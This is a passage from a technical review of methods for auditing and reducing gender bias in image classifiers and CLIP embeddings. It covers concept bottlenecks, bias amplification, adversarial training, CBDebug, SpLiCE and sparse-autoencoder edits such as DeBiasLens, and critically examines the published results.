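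The second cause is systematic error in labels from another model. The third row of the table shows that random errors do little harm, because they cancel out over many pictures. Errors don't cancel out if they depend on something in the image, as when a model reports a boat wherever it detects water. Suppose that, among people not wearing a necktie, CLIP reports one on 30% of men and 5% of women. A concept trained on these labels will partly measure gender.

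For this check, the auditor needs correct labels for a sample of pictures. For each concept, the auditor subtracts the correct label from the supplied one, then measures the average size of these errors and their correlation with each number in the embedding. A concept is probably unfaithful if its errors are both large and correlated with the embedding.

The paper suggests using the correlation to choose between labelling models. In the paper's results, Grounding DINO had the lowest average correlation (0.142, compared with 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3, another image model), but concepts trained on Grounding DINO's labels gave the worst result with the correct rule. Differences this small shouldn't determine the choice, and an auditor should also look at the size of the errors.

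### The case for allowing some leakage

A bottleneck assumes that its concepts capture everything in the image that helps to predict the class. When this assumption fails, the model either loses useful information or lets it leak through, according to *What's in the Bottle?* (Knab, Steinmann and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 100 works. In a medical example from Parisini and colleagues, a model recommends cancer treatment from concepts that describe a local biopsy, but the right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread. The model may learn to encode signs of spread in its score for "tumour grade", and a doctor who corrects the grade would then change the recommendation for the wrong reason.

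Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, replies that concept lists are nearly always incomplete, so a model with no leakage will often be too inaccurate to use. Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if the scores preserve the useful information that the named concepts lack and keep the information about each named concept in its own part of the representation. A person can then correct one concept without disturbing the rest.

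In the main experiment, a bird classifier had only 22 named concepts. A version designed to prevent leakage was 47.6% accurate. Another version added 500 unnamed numbers, and its training penalised wrong predictions made with all the named concepts set to their true values. It was 73.3% accurate, recognised the named concepts about equally well, and responded better to corrections. Espinosa Zarlenga also compared the five largest weights for each species in the two versions. On average, 4.3 of the five were the same, nearly as many as the 4.5 shared by two non-leaky models trained from different random starting points.

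This is good evidence that a model with leakage can still be corrected, but weaker evidence that its reasons are readable. The five largest weights may match while hundreds of smaller ones on unnamed numbers change the outcome, and much of the 26-point gain in accuracy presumably comes from those numbers. In a classifier of people, they could encode gender. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that such shortcuts can lead to unfairness, but regards them as a general problem of neural networks. A developer who mainly wants accuracy and the ability to correct mistakes may reasonably accept benign leakage, but an auditor who wants to remove a stereotype by deleting a named concept has much more reason to worry about it.

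### What to check before reading the weights

The auditor should first check whether the final layer receives anything other than the named scores. If it does, the auditor can replace those extra inputs with their averages and count how many predictions change, to measure how much of the classifier's behaviour the weights on the named scores leave out.

Next, for each of the concepts with the largest weights, the auditor labels a few hundred pictures like those the system will handle and reports hits and false alarms separately for each group. Overall accuracy isn't enough, because a model that never detects neckties is right 90% of the time if 10% of people wear one. The sample should include pictures where the context suggests a concept that is absent, such as doctors without stethoscopes. The auditor can also use the labels to test whether the model's concept scores predict gender better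 than the labels themselves do.

A developer can test how much of the accuracy depends on the named concepts by retraining the final layer on an equal number of random scores, with the same limit on weights per class. If accuracy barely changes, the developer can't cite it as evidence that the concepts are meaningful.

To check that a concept score measures what it is named after, the auditor should change the picture rather than the score. Changing the score by hand is a poor test because, in a linear layer, the totals always change by the weight times the change in the score, whatever the score measures. If the auditor edits out only the necktie, the score for "a necktie" should fall and the others should stay about the same. If the necktie score stays high for men who aren't wearing a tie, its weight partly measures the effect of looking like a man.

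## Reducing gender bias in a concept bottleneck

A developer who finds "a necktie" among the reasons for a prediction can delete that concept, but the remaining concept scores may carry the same information about gender. *Mitigating Bias in Concept Bottleneck Models for Fair and Interpretable Image Classification* (Tong, Salaun and colleagues, 2026) tested deletion and two other remedies on photographs of people. Deleting gendered concepts barely reduced the bias. Adversarial training reduced it the most, but this method works equally well on a classifier without concepts.

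### The photographs and the classifiers

The photographs come from ImSitu, which labels each picture with an action, such as "frying", and with who is performing it. The team counted a picture as male if the performer's label contained a word like "boy" or "husband", and as female if it contained one like "girl" or "bride". They kept the 200 most common actions, which left 20,792 photographs, 51.9% of them male. Individual actions are less balanced, with the more common gender accounting for 61.5% of an action's pictures on average.

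The bottleneck simplifies the label-free method by using CLIP's similarity scores directly as concept scores. GPT-3 generated the concepts, and 1,976 remained after the first filters, mostly objects and places such as "kettle" and "beach". A last filter removed those that matched no picture well.

The team compared this bottleneck with two other classifiers. One was CLIP alone, which classified images zero-shot using the 200 action names. The other was a direct classifier, a single layer trained on CLIP's image embeddings without concepts in between.

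### Bias amplification

A classifier can exaggerate a skew in its training data. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, proposed a way to measure this from gender predictability, which is how often a second classifier can guess the person's gender from the predicted labels alone:

bias amplification = gender predictability of the model's labels − gender predictability of equally inaccurate labels with random mistakes

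Suppose 60 of 100 pictures of cooking show women, and 60 of 100 pictures of repairing show men. Someone who sees only the correct labels and guesses "woman" for cooking and "man" for repairing will be right 60% of the time. Now suppose a model labels 20 pictures of men cooking as repairing and 20 pictures of women repairing as cooking, and makes no other mistakes, so all its mistakes follow the stereotype.

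| Labels | "Cooking" (women, men) | "Repairing" (women, men) | Gender guessed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 60, 40 | 40, 60 | 60% |
| 20% random mistakes | 56, 44 | 44, 56 | 56% |
| 20% mistakes that follow gender | 80, 20 | 20, 80 | 80% |

The bias amplification is 80 − 56, or 24 percentage points. Comparing the model with the correct labels would give only 20 points, because random mistakes make gender harder to guess, which would hide part of the effect. A model with zero amplification can still reproduce the skew in the data, as in the second row.

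Balancing the data does not solve the problem. When Wang and colleagues trained a network on ImSitu pictures with equal numbers of men and women for each action, amplification was 21.6 points, compared with 20.5 on the original data. They suggest that the network uses unlabelled features of the pictures. For example, if children often appear in pictures of cooking, and more often with women than with men, a network that links children to cooking will label too many women as cooking, even if the cooking pictures are balanced. A concept bottleneck seems like a natural remedy because, in theory, it keeps only the named concepts.

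### A small improvement over the direct classifier

The bottleneck removed little of the bias. CLIP alone labelled 30.7% of the pictures correctly and amplified bias by 7.12 points. The direct classifier reached 44.1% accuracy with 8.68 points of amplification, and the bottleneck reached 41.5% with 8.19 points. Replacing the embedding with named concepts therefore lowered accuracy by 2.6 points and amplification by only 0.49 points, even though few of the concepts have any obvious connection with gender. Most of the amplification was present in CLIP before anyone trained a classifier on ImSitu.

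A half-point difference may not be real. *Directional Bias Amplification* (2021) recommends reporting confidence intervals because a model's fairness varies from one training run to the next. Tong and colleagues averaged five runs but published no margins of error. The result also depends on the classifier that predicts gender. Wang and colleagues tried several classifier designs on COCO, another set of labelled photographs, and measured gender predictability between 68.8% and 71.0% for the same model.

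Tokas, Nair and Kerner (2024) also object in *DPA* that the measure doesn't show whether gender influences the predicted action or the action influences the predicted gender. This matters less for Tong and colleagues' classifiers, which predict only actions. But when Tokas and colleagues ranked nine ImSitu classifiers by how strongly a gender concept influenced their predictions, the second most sensitive model had the second lowest bias amplification. A model with low amplification may therefore still rely heavily on gender, although the sensitivity score is itself an estimate, so the disagreement doesn't prove that bias amplification is wrong.

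### Whether the concept layer could have hidden gender

The small improvement is unsurprising given the bottleneck's design. Radford and colleagues report that the version of CLIP used by Tong and colleagues has embeddings of 512 numbers. The concept layer had at least 1,000 scores, since one of the remedies kept the 1,000 highest. Schmalwasser and colleagues showed that even random scores can preserve an embedding if there are enough of them.

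Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, calculated how much a linear rule, such as one for guessing gender, can lose when there are fewer. If a developer replaces an embedding of d numbers with k random weighted sums of them, the average squared error of the best linear rule on the new scores is at most:

E(k) = λ(1 − k/d)‖w‖² if k is less than d, and 0 otherwise

Here λ is the largest variance of the embeddings in any direction, and ‖w‖² is the sum of the squared weights in the original rule. For an embedding of 512 numbers, 128 random scores lower the limit on the error by a quarter, and 512 lower it to zero, so any rule that guesses gender from the embedding would work just as well on the scores.

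Concept phrases are not random, and similar ones such as "a stove" and "an oven" partly duplicate each other, so preserving everything may take more than 512 of them. Experiments suggest that it doesn't take many more. Yan and colleagues cut the number of random phrases in their bird classifier from 512 to 256 without losing much accuracy.

A much narrower layer would be more likely to hide gender, but its concepts would have to be well chosen. Yan and colleagues developed a search method that picks a small set of attributes for a task. With 32 attributes, it distinguished 200 bird species with 60.3% accuracy, compared with 65.2% with 312 attributes. They tested it on animals, plants, food and objects, so it is unknown how well 32 concepts would describe human actions or how much they would reveal about gender.

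### Hundreds of small contributions

In Tong and colleagues' bottleneck, only the sparse final layer limits how much of this information reaches the prediction, and it does so loosely. For one photograph labelled "frying", 332 concepts contributed to the score. The largest contributions came from sensible concepts, including "a stove", "a kitchen" and "an oven". The 307 smallest contributions were individually negligible, but together they were about as large as the top eight combined.

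The small contributions decided the prediction. With all 332 contributions, the classifier correctly predicted "frying". When the team kept only the 25 largest for each class, the classifier predicted "cooking", with "frying" second. An auditor would have found the top 25 reasons convincing, but they don't lead to the classifier's actual prediction.

This is only one picture, and the two actions overlap so much that the mistake is mild. But gender is most likely to matter in close decisions like this, where small differences in many scores can change the result. Running the same test on every picture would show how often the readable reasons are enough.

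### Keeping only the highest concept scores

The first remedy limits how many concepts can contribute, usually by increasing the penalty that sets weights to zero. Tong and colleagues trained 15 versions with different penalties and concept filters. Fairness improved as the number of contributing concepts fell, but accuracy dropped from close to the direct classifier's with an average of 804 concepts to about 12% with 31. Oikarinen and colleagues' ImageNet classifier needed only about 30 weights per class, so actions seem harder than objects to classify with few concepts.

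The team's alternative is a top-k filter, which acts on the scores instead of the weights. It keeps the k highest concept scores for each picture and sets the rest to zero. Keeping 30 scores gave 37.5% accuracy, about three times the accuracy of the penalty with 31 concepts. This is probably because the filter can keep a different set of 30 concepts for each picture, while the penalty fixes the same few concepts for every picture of a class.

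In the team's main comparison, the filtered bottleneck was more accurate than the sparse one (43.35% against 41.51%) and had less amplification (7.84 points against 8.19). The filtered version must have kept many more than 30 scores, since 30 gave only 37.5% accuracy. Each prediction would then depend on a long list of concepts, which undermines the main reason for using a bottleneck. Rounding the scores to steps of half a standard deviation made little difference when k was low and reduced bias slightly when k was high.

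The filter needs no gender labels, so developers can use it on data that lacks them. Tong and colleagues suggest that it could reduce several biases at once, including race and age bias. That is plausible, but ImSitu has no labels for race or age, and they measured only gender. The filter also can't remove all gender information, because which concepts make the top k can still indicate gender. If "a blouse" is among the highest-scoring concepts for one picture and "a necktie" for another, the classifier can use that difference to infer gender without the exact scores.

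### Deleting gendered concepts

To find concepts to delete, Tong and colleagues trained the bottleneck to predict gender instead of actions and ranked the concepts by weight. They also had a language model rate how strongly each concept is associated with gender, a method that needs no gender labels. This produced a list of 46 concepts.

When the team deleted the roughly 50 concepts and retrained the final layer, bias amplification did not improve. At least 950 concepts remained, still far more than the 512 numbers in the embedding, so the new weights could recover gender from other concepts, much as the old ones had.

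The team then kept the original weights and set the deleted concepts' scores to zero only when classifying new pictures, so the classifier could not adapt. Zeroing the 50 concepts most predictive of gender reduced amplification by 0.5 points, and zeroing the language model's 46 reduced it by 0.3 points. Each change lowered accuracy by about 0.6 points.

Even these small gains may not be due to what the concepts mean. Damaging a classifier in any way tends to make its labels less informative about everything, including gender. Wang and colleagues tested for this by adding random noise to their network's embeddings. Only adversarial training consistently gave a better balance of accuracy and bias than noise did. The other methods they tried, including blurring people and blacking out faces, did not. The equivalent test for a bottleneck would be to zero 50 random concepts and see whether amplification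 falls by less than half a point.

The ranking method also tends to miss some of the concepts that contain information about gender. When several concepts contain the same information, a sparse classifier usually gives a large weight to one and little or none to the others. Deleting the 50 concepts with the largest weights can therefore leave close substitutes in place. An auditor could train a new gender classifier after each round of deletions and stop when the classifier does no better than chance. With hundreds of concepts left, that might take a very long time.

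### Which concepts should go

Even a perfect ranking would not settle which concepts to delete. These are the ten that counted most towards each gender:

| Male | Female |
|---|---|
| a chuck | a nurse |
| a jerk | a dolly |
| clay | a midwife |
| a mat | a pointed top |
| a football | a blouse |
| cloak and dagger type clothing | a receptionist desk |
| usually done with force | a blow dryer |
| a surgeon | a goal |
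| a necktie | a mixer |
| a tie rack | a therapist |

Tong and colleagues would delete "a necktie", "a tie rack", "a pointed top" and "a blouse", because they are proxies for gender through clothing. They find concepts like "a nurse", "a football" and "a blow dryer" harder to judge, because these can be real evidence of what someone is doing. A ball helps to identify kicking whoever is doing it, so deleting "a football" could make the classifier worse at recognising the action for both men and women.

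Some of the other entries may be on the list because CLIP associates the words with their other meanings. A chuck is the part of a drill that holds the bit, but Chuck is also a man's name. A dolly can be a cart or a doll. An auditor should look at the pictures that score highest for such a concept before deciding what it measures.

One way to decide is to check whether a concept helps identify the action among men alone and among women alone. If "a football" helps in both groups, it provides information besides gender. If "a necktie" helps only when men and women are mixed, the classifier is using it as a proxy for gender. "A nurse" could pass this test and still cause harm, because CLIP may give the concept a higher score for a woman than for a man in the same uniform. The developer could replace it with concepts that describe visible evidence, such as "a syringe" or "a bandage", and check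 those for the same problem.

Deleting everything that correlates with gender is not a realistic alternative, because even the background of a photograph can reveal gender, as Hirota and colleagues found. In *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets*, Meister, Zhao and colleagues (2022) could guess gender better than chance from only a picture's average red, green and blue values. They conclude that removing all such cues is largely infeasible, partly because some are needed to recognise what is in the picture.

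### Adversarial training

Adversarial training makes no decisions about individual concepts. It trains two models against each other: the classifier predicts the action, while an adversary tries to guess the person's gender from what the classifier produces. The classifier's training minimises:

error in predicting the action − λ × adversary's error in guessing gender

The minus sign rewards the classifier for making gender harder to guess, and λ sets how much accuracy can be lost in the process. Unlike the top-k filter, this method needs gender labels for the training pictures. Tong and colleagues applied it to all three trained classifiers.

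| Classifier | Accuracy | Bias amplification (points) | Accuracy, adversarial | Bias amplification, adversarial (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct, no concepts | 44.10% | 8.68 | 42.83% | 7.21 |
| Bottleneck, sparse | 41.51% | 8.19 | 40.06% | 6.87 |
| Bottleneck, top-k | 43.35% | 7.84 | 42.69% | 6.29 |

Amplification fell by 1.3 to 1.6 points in every case, about three times the drop from zeroing concepts. Accuracy fell by 0.7 to 1.5 points.

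Wang and colleagues introduced the method for image classifiers, where it reduced amplification on ImSitu from 20.5 to 6.6 points. Their adversary read an internal layer, and training could change the whole network to defeat it. Tong and colleagues left CLIP frozen and changed only the final layer, which probably limited the adversary's effect. The values from the two studies are not directly comparable because Wang and colleagues guessed gender from the network's raw output scores, which contain more information than the predicted labels that Tong and colleagues describe using.

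The paper's main claim is that its best model, an adversarially trained top-k bottleneck, reduces bias amplification by 28%, from 8.68 points for the direct classifier to 6.29. Switching to the bottleneck accounts for 0.84 points of that reduction, and adversarial training accounts for the other 1.55, or about two thirds. Adversarial training alone reduces the direct classifier's bias amplification by 17%, to 7.21 points.

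The fairest way to test the bottleneck is to compare the two adversarially trained models. The top-k version amplifies bias by 0.92 points less than the direct classifier, with nearly the same accuracy. If that difference is larger than the variation between runs, the bottleneck helps, but it is not the main source of the improvement.

Tong and colleagues argue that another advantage of the bottleneck is that a developer can see what the training changed. For "frying", the contributions of concepts clearly related to frying increased, while that of "a kitchen timer", which fits "cooking" just as well, decreased. But some of the largest changes involved concepts unrelated to frying, so the record of changes is only partly readable. Similarly, Meister and colleagues found that about 77% of the gender information removed by Wang and colleagues' method came from the scene rather than the person.

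### CBDebug: retraining with the rejected concepts as labels

Ordinary retraining fails because the data still reward the classifier for using gender. CBDebug, a method that Enouen and Galhotra (2025), in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining*, introduced, changes the data as well. A person reads the list of concepts and rejects those that should not affect the prediction. The program then uses the rejected concepts to decide which training pictures should count for more:

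1. It records the rejected concepts' scores for every training picture.
2. It makes a copy of these records with the class labels shuffled, which breaks any link between the rejected concepts and the classes.
3. It trains a small classifier to tell shuffled records from real ones. If this classifier gives a picture's record a probability p of being shuffled, the picture's weight is p ÷ (1 − p).
4. It blends some of the low-weight pictures with an image of a rejected concept, keeping the original class label.
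5. It retrains the bottleneck on the weighted and blended pictures.

In Waterbirds, the set of bird pictures with misleading backgrounds, a waterbird on water is typical of the real data. Its record looks real, so p is low and the picture counts for less. A waterbird on land looks more like a shuffled record and counts for more. For one user's choices, the average weights were:

| Pictures | Number | Average weight |
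|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 1.1 |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 2.9 |
| Waterbird on land | 56 | 7.1 |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 0.6 |

These weights reduce the share of landbirds on land from 95% to about 88% and raise the share of waterbirds on land from 5% to about 39%. The background is now much less informative about the type of bird, but it still partly predicts it. Blending is meant to weaken the remaining link, for example by adding bamboo to a picture of a waterbird on water.

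Six computer science students tested the method on Waterbirds and on pictures of cats and dogs. For the Waterbirds bottleneck with text concepts, worst-group accuracy was originally 25.8%. Deleting the rejected concepts lowered it to 13.9%, ordinary retraining raised it to 33.2%, and CBDebug raised it to 51.9%, though results varied widely between sessions. Ordinary retraining replaced rejected backgrounds such as "beach" and "forest" with new ones such as "water" and "bamboo", which resembles what Tong and colleagues suspect happened with gender.

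The closest Enouen and Galhotra came to testing social bias was on CelebA, where the classifier had to tell blond from dark hair and gender was the misleading cue. GPT-3.5, rather than a person, rejected the concepts.

| Method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original bottleneck | 76.2% | 8.7% |
| Rejected concepts deleted | 19.9% | 6.5% |
| Deleted, then ordinary retraining | 79.9% | 22.2% |
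| Weighting without blending | 73.9% | 53.3% |
| Full CBDebug | 68.7% | 51.3% |

CBDebug greatly improved accuracy for the worst group, but only to about chance level, and average accuracy fell by 7.5 points. Weighting alone did slightly better on both measures, so blending in images of rejected concepts did not help here. Retraining a different kind of classifier using Bias-to-Text's keywords had reached 90.4% accuracy for the worst group on CelebA. The bottleneck's small and rather odd set of concepts may partly explain the difference.

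The lists of top concepts would have misled an auditor. The original bottleneck relied on "male face" for dark hair and "female face" for blond hair. Both disappeared from the top five after ordinary retraining, yet worst-group accuracy was still only 22.2%. The top concepts for dark hair became "building", "counter" and "ceiling", which describe neither hair nor gender. Even after CBDebug, the list included "granite" and "mirror".

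This experiment concerns unequal accuracy, and Enouen and Galhotra did not test whether CBDebug weakens stereotypes about what men and women do. ImSitu would be a suitable test, but people would first have to agree on which concepts to reject. The students' choices of text concepts agreed only 51% of the time for birds and 45% for cats and dogs, even though the right answers there should be much less controversial than for "a nurse". CBDebug also treats a rejected concept as irrelevant to every class, so a developer could not keep "a nurse" as evidence that someone is giving an injection while stopping it from affecting the score for "cooking".

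## Splitting an embedding into named parts and deleting some of them

A concept bottleneck covers only the classes that its developer trained it to predict. Users can type anything into a photo search, so it has no fixed classes, and a developer who wants fairer results has to edit the embeddings that the search compares. Two methods are meant to make such edits readable. One rewrites an embedding as a sum of ordinary words. The other uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites an embedding as a few active features out of many thousands. With either method, the developer deletes the parts that seem to carry a stereotype and adds the rest back together.

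### Writing an image as a sum of words

SpLiCE, the method Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues present in *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)* (2024), relies on CLIP's embeddings being roughly additive. They tested this by placing two pictures in opposite corners of a blank image. The combined image's embedding was close but not identical to an average of the two pictures' embeddings, with a cosine of about 0.76 between them. If embeddings add up like this, a program can work backwards from an image's embedding to find the words whose text embeddings sum to it.

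The vocabulary consists of the 10,000 most common single words and 5,000 most common two-word phrases in LAION-400M captions. The team removed near-duplicates and ignored captions marked as not safe for work, so the list may lack some words for sexualised portrayals.

Image and text embeddings occupy different regions of the shared space. Two images have an average cosine of about 0.3, and so do two captions, but an image and a caption average close to zero. A sum of word embeddings with positive weights would therefore struggle to reach an image. To fix this, the program subtracts the average image embedding from every image and the average word embedding from every word, then rescales each result to length 1. It then finds the weights w that minimise:

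‖Cw − z‖² + 2λ × (sum of the weights), with no weight below zero

Here z is the centred image embedding and C is a matrix with one column for each word. The first term is the squared distance between the weighted sum of the word vectors and the image embedding. The second term penalises the total weight, which pushes most weights to exactly zero. A λ of around 0.2 or 0.3 usually leaves between 5 and 20 words. Bhalla and colleagues ruled out negative weights because "minus tiger" has no clear meaning. Allowing negative weights brought the sum slightly closer to the image embedding, but added words for things that weren't in the picture.

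An auditor can average the weights over a whole collection of images to see which words the model associates with them most strongly. In CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, the ten most common words for the class "woman" included "swimwear" and "bra". For "man", the only clothing words in the top 50 were "uniform", "tuxedo" and "apparel". The team then checked the photographs and found that at least 70 of the 600 in the "woman" class showed women in bikinis, in underwear or partly undressed.

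That is a bias in the photographs, which CLIP described correctly. In ImageNet's "kimono" class, however, "doll" was the seventh most common word, although every picture showed a real person. CLIP or the captions it learned from apparently associate people in kimonos with dolls. The word lists look alike in both cases, so an auditor has to check the pictures to tell whether the bias is in the photographs or the model.

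### Deleting the word "glasses"

To test editing, Bhalla and colleagues set the weights for "glasses" and "eyewear" to zero in CelebA photographs. They then measured how well CLIP could still recognise gender and glasses, zero-shot and with a simple classifier trained on the word weights.

| | Gender accuracy | Glasses accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP embeddings, zero-shot | 98% | 91% |
| Sum of words, zero-shot | 97% | 88% |
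| Sum of words without glasses, zero-shot | 96% | 69% |
| Trained classifier | 89% | 88% |
| Trained classifier without glasses | 85% | 59% |

The deletion mostly worked as intended, but some information about glasses remained in the zero-shot test, probably in related words that already had positive weights. The trained classifier also lost 4 points on gender, which suggests that glasses and gender overlap. *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) likewise reports that a CLIP-based gender classifier on CelebA moderately associated glasses with men.

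Gender would be much harder to remove than glasses because, as in Tong and colleagues' bottleneck, many other concepts also indicate it. Deleting "woman" and "man" would leave "bra" and "tuxedo" in place. The glasses test therefore shows that the method can remove a visible object, but provides little evidence about whether it can remove a protected attribute.

### What the sum of words leaves out

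With 20 to 35 words per picture, the rebuilt embeddings reached 66% zero-shot accuracy on a set of scene photographs, compared with 67% for the originals. The loss was larger on VOC 2007, a set of images of everyday objects, where accuracy fell from 92% to 83%. The rebuilt embeddings did not closely resemble the originals, and their cosine similarity to them was often no higher than that of embeddings rebuilt from 15,000 random vectors instead of the 15,000 words.

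Bhalla and colleagues suggest that the missing part is mostly "noise" unrelated to meaning, such as camera angle or lighting. In *Quantifying Structure in CLIP Embeddings*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) attribute it to the fixed vocabulary instead. They prove that if no combination of the words can reproduce the model's true concepts, the reconstruction error is at least σδ, where δ is the distance between the true concepts and the best combinations of words, and σ measures how much the pictures vary along the least used concept.

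The theorem is correct but probably doesn't explain the error. It allows combinations of any number of words, with positive or negative weights. An embedding in this version of CLIP has only 512 numbers, so 15,000 words can almost certainly reproduce any direction exactly, which makes δ zero. The error more likely comes from allowing only a few words, all with positive weights. Zero-shot accuracy fully recovered when Bhalla and colleagues allowed 512 words per picture, though an explanation that long is unreadable.

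Good classification doesn't show that the part of the embedding the words miss is harmless. That part could contain information about people that an object classifier doesn't need. Using the rebuilt embedding removes the whole missing part, including any such information, while subtracting only the deleted words from the original embedding leaves it in place.

Zhao and colleagues learn 50 directions from the images instead of using a fixed vocabulary, then name each direction with the text descriptions closest to it. Their reconstructions are closer to the original embeddings than those built from a fixed vocabulary. On Waterbirds, the set of birds with misleading backgrounds, removing the background directions raised worst-group accuracy from 38.1% to 60.7%. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose only from 74.2% to 75.1%. Rebuilding the embeddings from all 50 directions already gave 74.9%,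 so the deletion itself added just 0.2 points. Backgrounds were again much easier to remove than a misleading cue in pictures of people.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder also represents an embedding as a short sum, but it learns the parts from data instead of taking them from a list of words. It has an encoder, which computes the features, and a decoder, which rebuilds the embedding from them:

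features f = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

rebuilt embedding x̂ = W₂f + b₂

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training adjusts the tables W₁ and W₂ and the constants b₁ and b₂ to minimise ‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (sum of the features). As with the sum of words, this balances accuracy against using few features. Instead of penalising the sum of the features, some versions keep only a fixed number of the strongest ones.

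Each feature has an encoder direction, which determines which images activate it, and a decoder direction, which it adds to the rebuilt embedding. The two directions can differ, which matters when a developer decides how to remove a feature.

The features have no names at first. People usually name them by looking at the pictures that activate each one most, or a program names them by matching them to text.

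### DeBiasLens and its "social neurons"

An, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Debiasing of Vision-Language Models for Social Fairness*, introduced DeBiasLens, which uses sparse autoencoders to reduce bias in search and in generative models. They trained autoencoders on face photographs or captions without group labels, then used labels to find the features they call social neurons:

1. For each group, such as women, list the features that are active in at least 90% of the group's samples.
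2. Remove any feature that is also on another group's list.
3. From what remains, choose the feature with the highest average activation in the group.

The second step is weaker than it sounds because it can label a feature "female" even when the feature is active for most men. Suppose one feature is active for 95% of women and 93% of men, and another for 92% of women and 85% of men. The first is on both lists, so it is excluded. The second is only on the women's list, so it counts as "female".

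DeBiasLens sets the chosen features to zero, decodes the result, and blends it with the original embedding:

edited embedding = α × rebuilt embedding + (1 − α) × original embedding

The main experiments use α = 0.6, so 40% of the original embedding remains in the mixture, including whatever it encodes about gender.

The team searched FairFace with neutral texts that described people with adjectives, occupations, activities or stereotypes, and measured gender MaxSkew in the top 1,000 results. They edited the image encoder, the text encoder or both, in two versions of CLIP.

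| | Adjectives | Occupations | Activities | Stereotypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller CLIP (ViT-B/16), original | 0.219 | 0.335 | 0.198 | 0.325 |
| Image encoder edited | 0.142 | 0.215 | 0.200 | 0.183 |
| Text encoder edited | 0.071 | 0.162 | 0.142 | 0.081 |
| Both edited | 0.111 | 0.194 | 0.180 | 0.103 |
| Larger CLIP (ViT-L/14), original | 0.199 | 0.315 | 0.232 | 0.300 |
| Image encoder edited | 0.120 | 0.204 | 0.172 | 0.112 |
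| Text encoder edited | 0.163 | 0.276 | 0.269 | 0.212 |
| Both edited | 0.162 | 0.251 | 0.199 | 0.242 |

Most of the skews fell, some by more than half. The exception was activities, where editing the smaller model's image encoder left the skew unchanged and editing the larger model's text encoder made it worse. The better encoder to edit differed between the two models, and editing both was usually worse than editing the better one alone. For comparison, SANER, which adds a trained layer to the text encoder and has no readable parts, reached skews of 0.077 for activities and 0.145 for occupations on the smaller model.

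### Whether the chosen features caused the improvement

An and colleagues also deleted randomly chosen features from the smaller model's image encoder. These results use only the rebuilt embedding (α = 1). In a related table, the original model's gender skew is 0.188.

| Features deleted | Gender skew | Age skew | Race skew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.106 | 0.901 | 0.576 |
| Gender | 0.105 | 0.899 | 0.568 |
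| Age | 0.092 | 0.727 | 0.630 |
| Race | 0.113 | 0.878 | 0.435 |

For age and race, the choice of which features to delete clearly mattered. For gender, deleting random features worked almost as well as deleting the gender features, and deleting the age features worked better. With α = 0.6, the gender skew was 0.141 after deleting random features and 0.139 after deleting gender features. An and colleagues attribute the effect of the age features to the 40% of them that also respond to gender. This may be right, but it can't explain why deleting random features worked.

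A simpler explanation is that passing an image through the autoencoder removes detail, and some of that detail affects the gender balance of the results. Only about 20 features are active for each image, so a random feature is usually zero already and deleting it changes nothing. Accuracy on ten easy ImageNet classes fell from 99.5% to 97.5% at α = 0.6 and to 59.1% at α = 1, so the loss of detail is considerable. To measure this effect, an auditor should pass the images through the autoencoder without deleting any features and use the resulting skew as the baseline.

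Gender also remained easy to recover. A classifier predicted it correctly from 95.9% of the original embeddings, 95.2% of the blended ones and 92.7% of the fully rebuilt ones. Full rebuilding lowered accuracy by only about 3 points, although An and colleagues argue that it leaves no single direction that can separate the groups consistently, because different images activate different features.

The control experiment covers only the image encoder. In the text encoder, deleting gender features reduced gender skew and barely affected other attributes, which is better evidence that these features are specific to gender. Deleting random features from the text encoder would still be a useful check.

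Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, found a similar problem in language models. They trained autoencoders with part of the network kept at or near its random starting values. These scored about as well as fully trained ones on tests of feature interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and targeted editing (0.73 against 0.72). In artificial data with known features, three of four standard designs found only 7% to 9% of the true features, even though they reproduced 71% of the variation. Interpretable features and successful edits are therefore not enough to show that an autoencoder has found the concepts a model uses.

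### DeBiasLens in generative models

An and colleagues also edited the image encoders of two generative models, InternVL2-8B and LLaVA-1.5-7B. They asked yes-or-no questions about people in face photographs, such as whether a person could work under pressure, and counted the questions on which the answers for men and women differed significantly. The count fell by 40–50% for InternVL2. For LLaVA, the share of such questions fell from 62% to 50%, with no loss on a general test of perception and reasoning. For questions about occupations, the share hardly changed at α = 0.6, falling from 35% to 32.5%.

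These figures need some caution, because a count of significant differences can fall when answers become noisier, not just when they become fairer. The SB-Bench results avoid this problem because they measure accuracy on questions where the picture gives no evidence and the right answer is that nobody can tell. Deleting gender features raised InternVL2's accuracy on gender questions from 83.8% to 86.7%, and on age questions from 43.1% to 47.5%.

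The edit thus helped more with age than with gender. Deleting age features instead gave 86.6% and 47.5%, and at α = 1 the two edits' scores were identical to two decimal places. The model became more careful about judging people, but the choice of features seems to have made little difference. This may not matter to a developer who only wants better answers, but an auditor can't use the result to claim that the deleted features were the source of the gender bias.

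### Deleting features or projecting them out

The decoder direction is what a deleted feature would have added to the embedding. Bărbălau, Păduraru and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders*, argue that developers should remove the encoder direction instead, because it determines what the feature detects. Their method, Select-and-Project, chooses 16 features related to gender, trains a classifier to guess gender from them, and uses the classifier's weights to combine their encoder directions into one axis, v. It then removes the part of each embedding x that lies along this axis:

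edited x = x − (x·v ÷ v·v) v

Combining the directions matters because the autoencoder's features are rarely about gender alone. Bărbălau and colleagues describe them as closer to "human + male" and "human + female". Removing both directions would also remove information about hair and eyes, since these belong to the "human" part. But if the classifier gives one feature a weight of 1 and the other −1, the human parts cancel:

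(human + male) − (human + female) = male − female

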